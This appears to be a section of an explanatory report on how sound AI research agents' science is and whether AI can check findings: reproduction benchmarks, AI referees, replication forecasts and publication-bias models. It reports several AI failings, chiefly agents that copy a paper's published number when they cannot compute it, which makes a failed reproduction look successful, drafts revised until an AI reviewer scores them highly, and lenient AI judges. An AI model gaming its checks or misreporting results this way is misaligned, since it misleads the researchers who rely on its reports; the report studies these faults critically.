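According to *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), the programming language XDL can turn published chemistry procedures into instructions for a robot, and later projects have run shared protocols on different platforms. But the approach still works mainly in chemistry, and connecting new instruments takes a lot of engineering. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) also warns that self-driving laboratories can be brittle and too closely tuned to one application. Many of these laboratories are therefore one of a kind, and another group that wants to repeat an experiment may have to build a similar machine or do the work by hand.

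## How sound is the research that AI agents do?

Even when robots run an experiment perfectly, the study can go wrong if someone chooses a poor hypothesis or misreads the result. AI research agents now choose hypotheses and interpret results, and some also write the paper.

### From a question to a paper

*ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that produces machine-learning papers. Its developers tried it on 49 problems from papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had singled out as "Spotlights" that year. For each problem, the system works roughly like this:

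1. It takes the best human method as the one to beat and proposes ideas for overcoming that method's weaknesses.
2. It tests an idea, uses the results to refine it and tests it again. Most of the gain over the human method comes in the early rounds.
3. It drafts a paper.
4. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises the draft.
5. A "Rebuttal Agent" runs extra experiments to answer the criticism, and the system revises the draft.

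The system answers a referee's objections faster than most human authors can. But if it keeps revising until its reviewer accepts the draft, it may only be learning to produce what that reviewer scores highly. The developers concede that better scores from ScholarPeer are unsurprising, so they also tested the drafts with a different AI, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. It also accepted more of them after revision, but the two AI reviewers may favor similar papers.

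A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), found only nine systems that run the whole research cycle by themselves. In seven of them, a mechanical test such as a simulator or a working program decides whether a result is good. For another, only the developers vouch for the cycle. Outside physical experiments confirmed the work of just one, a materials-science system called CAMEO, which dates from 2020 and contains no language model. The survey warns that when one language model judges another's work, if the judge misses a fabricated result even once, later runs will treat it as established.

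### Ideas that went to the laboratory

Co-Scientist, the Google system behind the superbug hypothesis and the liver drugs, leaves the experiments to people. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the work among several agents that all use Google's Gemini model. One writes hypotheses, another checks them against the literature, and another compares them in simulated debates. Each debate changes the hypotheses' Elo ratings, which are scores like those used to rank chess players. A further agent rewrites the better hypotheses and returns them to the debates.

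The ratings rise the longer the tournament runs, but Gemini assigns them. The team therefore also asked the experts who had set 11 of the research problems to rank Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three ordinary models, including OpenAI's o1. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Four equally good systems would each average about 2.5, so with only 11 problems the lead could easily be luck. This version ran on Gemini 2.0, according to Nature Asia, and newer models may do better.

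The laboratory results are more informative. Oncologists reviewed Co-Scientist's 30 top drug suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked five, and three of them worked against leukaemia cells in a dish. The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked. In one line of leukaemia cells, it reached half its full effect at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 in the non-cancerous control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to treat them would harm the control cells first.

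Four of the eight drugs therefore showed an effect, although some already had evidence in their favour. Co-Scientist's contribution is hard to judge because the leukaemia tests, unlike Peltz's liver experiment, did not include drugs that specialists had chosen on their own.

Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, appeared in *Nature* alongside Co-Scientist. According to Clinical Laboratory International, two of Robin's agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, while a third, Finch, interprets laboratory results and proposes follow-up experiments. Robin suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Human scientists ran the experiments and changed one of them. A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that Robin had proposed using fresh retinal cells and fragments of light-sensing cells, but the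 laboratory used a standard cell line and beads, which were quicker to get. The same reader suggested cheaply testing whether any such system's ranking is useful by screening a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones and checking whether the top ones do better.

### Checking one statement at a time

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, analyses data that scientists give it. In a run of up to 12 hours, it writes about 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and sums up its findings in a few reports. In November 2025, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked scientists to check each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

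| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos's data analysis compares well with published research, since SCORE could reproduce only about three-quarters of the papers it tested even approximately. Kosmos had an easier task, though, because its collaborators supplied well-prepared data. It is weaker at synthesis, the step from the numbers to a conclusion. Its true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 35% to 77%, because the sample had only 19 statements. But its developers acknowledge that it tends to make claims that are too strong and to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance.

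In one run, Kosmos analysed the chemicals in the brains of mice in a protective, hibernation-like state, and its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals matched the original researchers' almost exactly. It then ruled out a rival explanation that involved the brain making new molecules. But the data could not settle that question, because they showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it.

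A typical Kosmos discovery rests on about 25 claims, and at these rates about five of them would be wrong. The discovery can still hold if those errors are in details, but not if one of them is in its conclusion.

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested the AI agent Kosmos on three problems in radiation biology. As a negative control, they checked whether the patterns it claimed were stronger than those produced by randomly chosen genes. One finding, about a gene called *CDO1*, was well supported. Nusrat and Nusrat called the second, a 12-gene signature, uncertain because it beat random signatures but had an accuracy score of only 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The third, a link between cells' response to DNA damage and the tumour-suppressing gene *p53*, did no better than five random genes. An agent could run this control itself before reporting a result.

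### Papers before referees

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, writes complete papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the system's developers submitted three of them in 2025 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The referees knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which was enough for acceptance and put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted, and the developers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

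In August 2026, Schmidgall and colleagues presented a version of Co-Scientist that also runs experiments and writes manuscripts (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*). Thirty experts wrote 450 double-blind reviews of its papers, which showed that reliability modules reduced invented content and plagiarism. This is progress, but many errors may remain. Kong and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to June 2026, conclude that systems that write whole papers do not yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences. They also note that AI-generated ideas often look promising until someone implements them.

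### Results without scientific reasoning

An agent can reach a right answer by an unsound method, and scoring only its answers would not reveal this. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the steps agents took to reach their answers. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields, such as simulating molecules or working out which metal ions a solution contains. The agents used GPT-4o from August 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 or the open model GPT-OSS-120b. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step as, for example, forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or changing a belief.

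In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered a result and didn't use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71% it never revised a belief. It ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7% of the runs. The agents did well on routine simulations, but even the best scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the tasks that required identifying ions or molecules. Stronger models had more knowledge and made fewer mistakes, but their reasoning had much the same structure.

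The figure of 68% probably overstates the problem. Agents ignored results most often in routine tasks (82% of runs), where a result may only confirm that a step worked and need no response. The rate was lower but still high, at 60%, in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses. A language model also did the labelling, including for some of its own work. The rates would be easier to interpret alongside the same rates for human scientists, who also sometimes ignore awkward results.

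When Ríos-García and colleagues showed agents the first steps of a successful attempt, the agents did better on routine tasks. On hypothesis-driven tasks, they improved only after seeing nearly the whole solution. The team concludes that developers will have to train models to reason better, because better instructions and tools will not be enough.

### Agents that rarely say no

Research also needs someone to throw out weak ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports a study in which 26 language models proposed hypotheses about puzzles from recent papers, and the papers' authors supplied more than 25,000 sets of ratings. Every model proposed fewer null hypotheses, which predict that an effect is absent, than the human authors did. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. This matters less than it sounds, because only 0.8%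 of the human papers contained a null hypothesis.

A bigger problem is that the models were lenient judges. The experts gave weak ideas low marks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research rated nearly everything as fairly good. Telling the models to use the whole scale made little difference. They also rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than the human authors' ideas. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI ideas an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9, compared with 4.36 for the human ideas. The experts' ratings did not support this preference.

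A lenient judge hardly improves the base rate. Suppose an agent generates 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and a laboratory tests those that the judge approves, with 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05:

| Judge | True ideas approved | False ideas approved | Positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 64% |
| Lenient | 95 | 765 | 67% |
| Strict | 80 | 180 | 88% |

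The strict judge rejects some good ideas but saves the laboratory about three-quarters of the tests. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings, and it outperformed the leading AI judges by up to 27%. But it learned the scientists' preference for likely, familiar ideas over novel ones.

Benchmarks can encourage the same fault. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) put agents in five virtual worlds, each with about five invented laws of nature, and counted how many they discovered. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. Each score is the best of three runs. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge that false laws aren't penalized, so an agent that reports three real laws and two false ones scores the same as one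 that reports only the three real ones.

### Learning from a literature without failures

Agents learn about science mostly from published papers, which underreport null results. Gottweis and colleagues list this among Co-Scientist's limitations. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that AI will make publication bias worse, and measures the problem with a "null result gap", the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful and subtracts a replication rate of 36%, which gives a gap of 0.56.

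The replication rates were measured, but the gap is a rough estimate and probably too large. SCORE's newer figures, in which 89.6% of claims were significant and 55.1% replicated, would give a gap of about 0.35.

The claim that AI amplifies this bias 2.18 times is conjecture. Chauhan multiplies three numbers: 1.4 because searches favour positive papers, 1.3 because language models write tidy summaries, and 1.2 because AI judges give confident claims higher ratings. Each bias has some evidence. In one study, AI summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of cases. But Chauhan chose the multipliers by judgement and did not measure them in a working agent. If each were 1.1, the product would be 1.33.

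No one has shown the feedback loop that Chauhan fears, in which agents' papers enter the literature and mislead later agents. But one of the paper's hypothetical examples is plausible. Many psychologists believed that self-control runs down with use, but a large replication in 2016 found little support for the idea. An agent that retrieved only the earlier papers would find convincing evidence for the idea and might propose it again.

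### One mistake, many copies

Suppose 20 laboratories study the same question, and a misleading feature of the data leads one analyst in five to the wrong answer. If the analysts are independent, about four of the 20 papers will be wrong, and the chance that most of them are wrong is below one in a thousand. Readers will notice the disagreement and can look for its cause. Now suppose all 20 laboratories use copies of one model, which either makes this mistake every time or never makes it. The average number of wrong papers is still four, but there is a 20% chance that all 20 are wrong, and their agreement will then look like successful replication.

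Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *r*, averaging the answers of *n* agents is only as accurate as averaging those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred agents are equivalent to about five independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above five.

Nobody has a good estimate of *r* for scientific work. Mitchener and colleagues found that separate runs of Kosmos don't always reach the same discoveries, so copies vary somewhat. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, models that answer without a reasoning phase proposed similar hypotheses, while reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as those of human authors. But agents with different ideas can still make the same mistake when they analyse the data. Human errors aren't fully independent either,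 as when dozens of teams made similar mistakes about candidate genes for depression.

Who does the checking therefore matters. Kosmos's developers had their own data-analysis agent repeat the work behind two of its findings several times to confirm them. They also tested the findings on data from other research groups, which is much stronger evidence. The effect in one finding, about ageing brain cells, was smaller in the new data. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh copy of the agent review every result. A fresh copy starts without the first one's assumptions but has the same training.

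One advantage of shared errors is that they can be corrected far faster than a bad habit among thousands of human scientists. Once somebody finds a flaw in a model, its developers can correct it in every future copy, and users can search for old results that depended on it.

### Better experiments than the experts chose

Many of these evaluations used models that are now old. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that later models keep the abilities earlier ones have demonstrated but may not repeat their failures. Rowstron and Chadha also saw large gains in their virtual worlds over about six months.

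The clearest evidence of progress comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The 24 human experts worked through the same agent, so coding skill made no difference. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor, and the final score came from data hidden from both people and models. A model counted as twice as efficient as an expert if it matched in 10 hours what the expert achieved in 20.

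Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

The problems were easier to judge than most science because every experiment quickly received an accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the human experts did not attempt the harder version. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new idea, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions.

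Agents also leave better records than people usually do. Kosmos links every statement to the code or paper behind it, whereas SCORE could get the original data for only about a quarter of the papers it sampled. Some recent findings have also passed physical tests. Schmidgall and colleagues followed recipes from the extended Co-Scientist and grew single-layer films of three semiconductors on the first attempt. In another experiment, they made a material that resembled their target but reported that its atomic structure was still unconfirmed, a caution that the first A-Lab paper lacked.

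In TasteVal, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake random variation for progress, a weakness that matches the earlier complaints about reasoning. The best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down the result it expected and the conditions under which it would abandon the experiment. Ríos-García and colleagues thought better instructions and tools could not produce these habits. The extra thinking raised the model's total cost by 53% and its efficiency by an estimated 38%, although the margin of error for efficiency includes no gain.

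## Can AI check findings as fast as it produces them?

An AI research agent can produce a finding in a few hours. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) lists several jobs involved in checking whether a finding is right: identifying the main claims, locating the evidence for each, uncovering unstated assumptions, and judging whether the evidence supports the claims and the methods suit the question. Some checks take far more work than others. AI has become good at one of the easiest, rerunning a study's original code, but harder checks need judgement and the hardest need new data.

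### Rerunning the code

Rerunning published code is hard because the code may depend on software that has since changed, or on folders that exist only on the author's computer. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results. When it came out in 2024, the best agent solved only 19% of the hardest tasks.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two newer agents the data and code from 54 social science papers and set them 221 tasks, such as reporting one number from a statistical analysis. Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.6) answered 93.4% correctly, and OpenAI's Codex (using GPT-5.3-Codex) answered 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex for 36%. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, often because the code would not run on a new machine, a fault that Claude Code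 repaired every time.

These figures measure how well the agents perform, not how reproducible the literature is. The team kept only papers with available data and code, dropped those whose code did not produce at least two of the published figures or tables, and, apart from ten special tasks, used only results that came out identical in three manual runs. A perfect agent would therefore have scored 100%, so a score of 93% does not show that 93% of social science is reproducible. SCORE, which began with an ordinary sample of papers, could get the data for only about a quarter of them. In O'Connell's *ClaroAI-Bench*, which is closer to real conditions, an agent had to find the data and code for 33 computational biomedical papers by itself. It reproduced 20 of them, and did much better on papers whose data and code were accessible.

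Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that lacked some of the data or code, so the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Claude Code and Codex both recognised all ten in all three runs. When the team also gave them the published paper, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63.3% (11 wrong answers out of 30) and Codex's to 90% (3 wrong). The agents tended to copy the published number when they could not calculate it. This mistake is especially serious for a checker because a copied number looks like a successful reproduction.

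In a third version, the instructions told the agents to try other defensible analyses and choose the results closest to the paper's. Claude Code got 70% of the ten tasks right and Codex 60%. With the paper but without this instruction, they had scored 63.3% and 90%, so only Codex did worse with the instruction. Ten tasks are too few to say much about either agent.

Alizadeh and colleagues worry that such instructions encourage specification search. If the code gave an effect of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08, and the paper reported 0.18 with a p-value of 0.03, an agent might drop some participants or change the control variables until the numbers agreed. The worry is reasonable, but the experiment mostly caught agents filling gaps with numbers from the paper, which is a cruder problem. It could hardly have detected specification search, because wherever the code ran properly, the correct answer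 matched the published one.

Hiding the published result from the agent would prevent both problems and take almost no effort. The names of a paper and its authors can also reveal the answer. On the social science part of CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when the files included these names. Without them, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

Agents can also compare a paper's claims with its code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used agents to check 100 random papers from NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. One pass looked for discrepancies and a second tried to refute them. The agents reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with code, many of them missing code or differences between the described method and the program. Eleven machine-learning researchers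 examined 120 of these findings and judged two wrong and ten more trivial. The system therefore raises few false alarms, but this test didn't measure how many faults it missed.

### Rebuilding the analysis from the paper

Rerunning code repeats any mistake in it. A more independent check is to have an analyst write new code from the data and a description of the method. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had agents do this for 48 economics and political science papers that human teams had already reproduced. A language model first extracted each paper's methods and made copies of its tables with the numbers blanked out. The agents then filled in the tables without seeing the paper, its code or its results.

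The best system, GPT-5.4 running in a program called OpenCode, agreed with the original paper on whether an effect was positive or negative in 91% of cases. Guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. More than 80% of its estimates fell within the original margin of error. Both of the system's scores leave out the 14% of estimates it never produced. If those count as misses, it got the direction right in about 78% of cases. No system almost perfectly reproduced more than about a fifth of the papers.

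The same agent also gave different answers on different runs. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the systems three times on 20 papers, and 25–32% of the estimates changed between runs by more than the original margin of error. A single mismatch between an agent's estimate and a paper's is therefore weak evidence against the paper.

Another AI agent diagnosed the mismatches and attributed the largest group to papers whose descriptions were vague or contradicted their own code. One paper, for example, did not say which number stood for Democrats in its dataset. One agent guessed 100, and another correctly guessed 200. People audited 49 of the diagnoses and confirmed 33, so the group sizes are only rough estimates.

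A match between an agent's result and a paper's is much more informative than a mismatch. An agent that has not seen the answer is unlikely to get the same number by luck, so a match suggests that the code does what the paper describes. After a mismatch, somebody has to find out whether the agent, the paper or the data is at fault. Agents could therefore clear many analyses with little effort and leave people fewer to check. They could also help authors before publication, since a description that confuses an agent will probably confuse a human replicator too.

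### Checking a whole conference

Machine learning suits this kind of checking because its experiments run on computers. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, held an open contest from 15 July to 2 August 2026 to check the papers accepted by that year's ICML (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). Entrants used an AI agent to check a paper and published a logbook of what it did, and an AI judge gave a verdict on each claim.

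Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 papers (12%). They falsified or contested at least one claim in 23%. Independent attempts gave conflicting results for 242 papers.

The 51% is a low bar because papers usually had several claims, about five each in the logbooks of the two leading entrants. The 23% could be too high, because some claimed falsifications turned out to be wrong when people reviewed them. It could also be too low, because many papers remained undecided when materials were missing or entrants tested the claims only on a small scale.

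Small or short tests can miss a lot. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena set out to check a paper about how training can teach a model to deceive. According to the logbook, the entrant gave five maths problems to a small, ready-made model, which solved two. The model was not trained during the test, so the result could not show whether training causes deception. The entrant labelled the test toy-scale, and Hugging Face's (2026) rules gave such tests half the points of a full one. Abid reports that some counterexamples appeared only late in an experiment, so entrants who stopped early missed them.

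The rules also counted a test as full if the entrant replaced the original AI model with a similar free one and documented the swap. Such a test shows whether a result is robust, not whether it is reproducible. Success is more impressive than it would be with the original model, but failure may mean only that the finding does not carry over to the second model.

The judge, the language model GLM-5.2, also gave contradictory verdicts. In a discussion started by ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, a commenter re-counted the public verdicts and found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a theorem that was supposed to hold for values of a setting up to and including two-thirds. ProCreations tested two-thirds itself and found that the theorem failed there. Another entrant tested four smaller values, attributed a miss close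 to the limit to slow convergence, and reported success. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own conclusion. Its verdicts describe how well a logbook supports its claim, so a reader who wants to assess the paper has to compare the logbooks.

The leading entrant had 363 judged logbooks in a 19-day contest, or about 19 a day, a pace that made careful reading unlikely. Still, the contest turned up errors that the referees had let through, including a flawed theorem and a program that did not use the formula its paper described. Authors have confirmed several of these findings and begun corrections.

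A stricter audit of the same conference had worse results. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article ("OpenAI researcher: we no longer read papers"), describes how the company SAI used AI to check all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks, the top 0.7% of submissions. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight. The article says that SAI completed 105 reproductions, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports the same results out of 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. On either count, SAI reproduced more than 80% of the claims in fewer than one paper in ten.

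Many of these failures don't show that the paper was wrong. Some code lacked files, and four papers relied on AI models that had since gone offline, so nobody can repeat their experiments exactly. But one paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, while the authors' released version trained 6.31%.

In SAI's audit, the median cost of reproducing one paper in full was about $8,900, and for 17 papers it exceeded $100,000. By comparison, The AI Scientist could write a paper for about $15. The comparison is unfair, because papers chosen for talks at ICML often involve much larger experiments than the ones The AI Scientist ran. But when checking a result means repeating the experiment, better agents reduce only the cost of labour, not the cost of computing.

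### Predicting which findings will replicate

Checking studies of people, cells or materials usually requires new data, which is slow and expensive to collect. SCORE therefore also tested how well people and software could predict which findings would replicate. Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that the human experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications. About half of SCORE's papers replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The project's AI systems also did better than chance, but Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, said they would need to become far more accurate before anyone could use them on their own.

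A mediocre forecast can still save work. Suppose half of 100 claims would replicate, and a forecaster judges three-quarters of each half correctly. The forecaster would doubt 50 claims, about 37 of which would fail to replicate. A team that can run only 50 replications would catch about 37 bad claims by testing the doubted ones, but only about 25 by choosing at random. However, the team would never test the other 13 or so bad claims, because the forecaster trusted them.

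In 2025 the Center for Open Science began a public contest to improve automated forecasts of whether research claims will replicate. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint about the first two rounds, calls such forecasts "promising but unproven". The third round used only 41 claims, all from research on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science notes that these claims replicated about ten percentage points less often than the earlier ones. Teams that knew the earlier results may therefore have expected too many successes, so the round is weak evidence about whether the forecasts could be trusted in a new field.

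*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) found that prediction markets, in which researchers bet on whether a finding will replicate, were also too optimistic on average. A statistical estimate called predictive power came close to the real replication rates. The evidence against the markets is modest (p = 0.084).

SCORE's papers also date from 2009 to 2018, so a forecaster that learned the signs of careful work from them may do badly on papers written since chatbots became common. For example, polished prose used to be associated with a better chance of publication, but Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite among AI-assisted papers.

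### AI as a referee

Referees normally read a study before anyone reruns or replicates it, and editors have trouble finding enough referees. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites figures from Elsevier, whose journals received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, so editors now ask four or five people to get one review. Invitations more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, so reviewers were accepting at least as many as before, and the shortage comes mainly from the increase in requests.

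An AI can review a paper within minutes, but it may miss important errors. Dycke and Gurevych, and separately Xi and colleagues, built software that alters a paper so that one of its key claims no longer holds. When they tested language models on the altered papers, the models missed most of the errors. AI reviewers also tend to be lenient. Russo and colleagues found that reviews written with AI help raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance, and scientists saw similar leniency when models rated hypotheses.

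AI does better with a narrower job. 程 describes a GPT-5-based system that looked only for objective errors in published AI papers and ignored their novelty and importance. It flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper, more than half of them in mathematics or formulas. Just under a third of NeurIPS papers contained at least one error that could change how a reader interprets the results. The NeurIPS average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, though longer papers could explain some of the increase. All of these papers had passed human review, so an AI checker can catch errors that reviewers miss. The best use of AI in peer review may be to search for specific faults, while people judge whether the study answers its question.

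Journals and conferences also have to know whether people or language models are doing the reviewing. ICML let its 2026 reviewers work under one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that some reviewers broke the rules they had explicitly agreed to.

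Even a perfect referee sees only the finished manuscript, and would need an AI agent's logs to know how many analyses it tried before writing the paper. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), which interprets this as showing the limits of checking only the final text.

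### When writing gets cheaper faster than reading

Checking findings has become easier over the same years as writing them up, and the reliability of science depends partly on which gets easier faster. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, uses a simple model to work out what happens if writing gets easier faster than checking.

In the model, readers know each author's reputation, *ρ*, which is the probability that the author's paper is correct. They can ignore a paper, trust it without checking, or check it and use it only if it is correct. Suppose that a reader gains 1 from using a correct result and loses 2 from using a wrong one. The reader's average gain is then 0 from ignoring a paper, *ρ* − 2(1 − *ρ*) from trusting it, and *ρ* − *c* from checking it, where *c* is the effort of checking, in the same units. Checking is better than ignoring when *ρ* is above *c*, and better than trusting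 when 2(1 − *ρ*) is above *c*.

| Cost of a check (*c*) | Readers ignore authors with a reputation | Readers check | Readers trust unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 10% | 10–95% | 95% or more |
| 0.4 | below 40% | 40–80% | 80% or more |
| 0.6 | below 60% | 60–70% | 70% or more |
| 0.67 or more | below 67% | nobody | 67% or more |

Checking a paper mostly takes the reader's time, which is limited. As papers multiply, there are more of them for each hour of reading, so checking any one becomes harder to justify. Readers then ignore papers by unknown authors and trust papers by famous ones, without checking either. If writing a paper comes to take almost no effort, readers will check almost none of them and judge the rest by reputation alone.

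Referees may already judge papers partly by who wrote them. Kuhle cites an experiment in which different referees saw the same paper with different author lists. The share recommending rejection was 23% when the paper named only a Nobel laureate, 48% when it named no one, and 65% when it named only the junior co-author.

The process can also reverse, because the outcome depends on the effort of writing a paper relative to the attention needed to check it. If AI cuts the effort of writing to a tenth and the attention needed for checking to a twentieth, readers will check a wider range of authors than before. If it cuts the attention needed for checking only to a fifth, the range will narrow. Readers would still check five times as many papers as before, but those papers would be a smaller share of a literature that had grown about tenfold. More true findings would pass a check, but a paper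 picked at random would be less likely to have been checked.

Kuhle doesn't estimate whether writing or checking is getting easier faster, and the answer probably depends on the kind of check. Rerunning code has become so much easier since 2024 that it may have kept up with writing. The model also takes researchers' reputations as given. Researchers who earned theirs before chatbots may now check their own work less carefully, and readers who trust them without checking would be slow to notice.

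Readers who cannot keep up might ask an AI to summarise the literature. In Kuhle's model, the summary gives the majority view, and some of the papers repeat one AI model's answer. Suppose that this answer is wrong, while careful papers are right 80% of the time. If 30% of the papers copy the AI, then 80% of the other 70% are right, which is 56% of the total, and the summary is correct. The summary becomes wrong once more than 37.5% of the papers copy the AI. At 40%, for example, only 48% of the papers are right, and everyone who asks for a summary gets the same wrong answer.

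An AI referee can make this worse. If it accepts every paper that agrees with its own wrong answer but only half of those that disagree, the tipping point falls to about 17%. If it accepts only one in five of the papers that disagree, the summary will be wrong even when no author has used AI. Kuhle therefore suggests that summaries draw on unrefereed preprints.

These results depend on a summary that gives every paper equal weight, whereas a good literature review gives more weight to careful studies. An AI referee also need not favour its own opinion. The judge in the ICML contest accepted evidence on both sides of the same claim, which is a different fault from the one Kuhle fears.

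In Achim's model, journal editors cannot see quality directly, so they take ambitious, extensive work as a sign of a strong researcher. When AI lets weaker researchers imitate such work, referees spend more of their time on weak papers, find reviewing less worthwhile, and volunteer less. Past a certain point, making research easier to produce stops adding to the stock of checked knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor assigns reviews as well as possible. This harm would not occur if editors could observe quality, so a quick, reliable test of quality would be worth more to a journal than extra referees who cannot tell good papers from bad. Achim notes that society could still come out ahead overall, because producing research would take fewer resources.

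### What still needs new data

A check that uses only the original data cannot show whether those data are misleading. If the nappers in the memory study had a quieter room, an agent that reran the code or rebuilt the analysis would still confirm the result, and an AI referee would find nothing wrong unless the paper mentioned the rooms. Most early papers on candidate genes for depression would probably also have passed a rerun, because their flaws were small samples and unpublished null results. This problem is largely absent in mathematics, because checking a proof requires no new observations.

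About two-fifths of SCORE's replications used data that already existed. Agents could speed up this kind of replication, and Kohler and colleagues mention a test in which agents look for new data and use them to examine a paper's hypothesis. But most of SCORE's replications needed freshly collected data. An agent can write the study plan and analysis code in advance, but volunteers still have to take part and be paid.

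Replication by people is hard to scale up. According to Zimmer, scientists publish more than 10 million studies and other works a year, while SCORE, which began in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers, repeated 164 studies. Forecasts can help researchers choose which findings to repeat. Rerunning a paper's analysis on its own data takes little effort and can rule out papers whose results don't reproduce, but someone still has to repeat the study to check each remaining finding.

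That wait can be long. In 1976, archaeologists discovered a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile and concluded that it was about 14,500 years old, much older than previously known evidence of people in the Americas. Almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the work. In March 2026, that team reported that people had lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original team disputes the new date, and recalculating the old measurements is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

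## Why does speed help some fields more than others?

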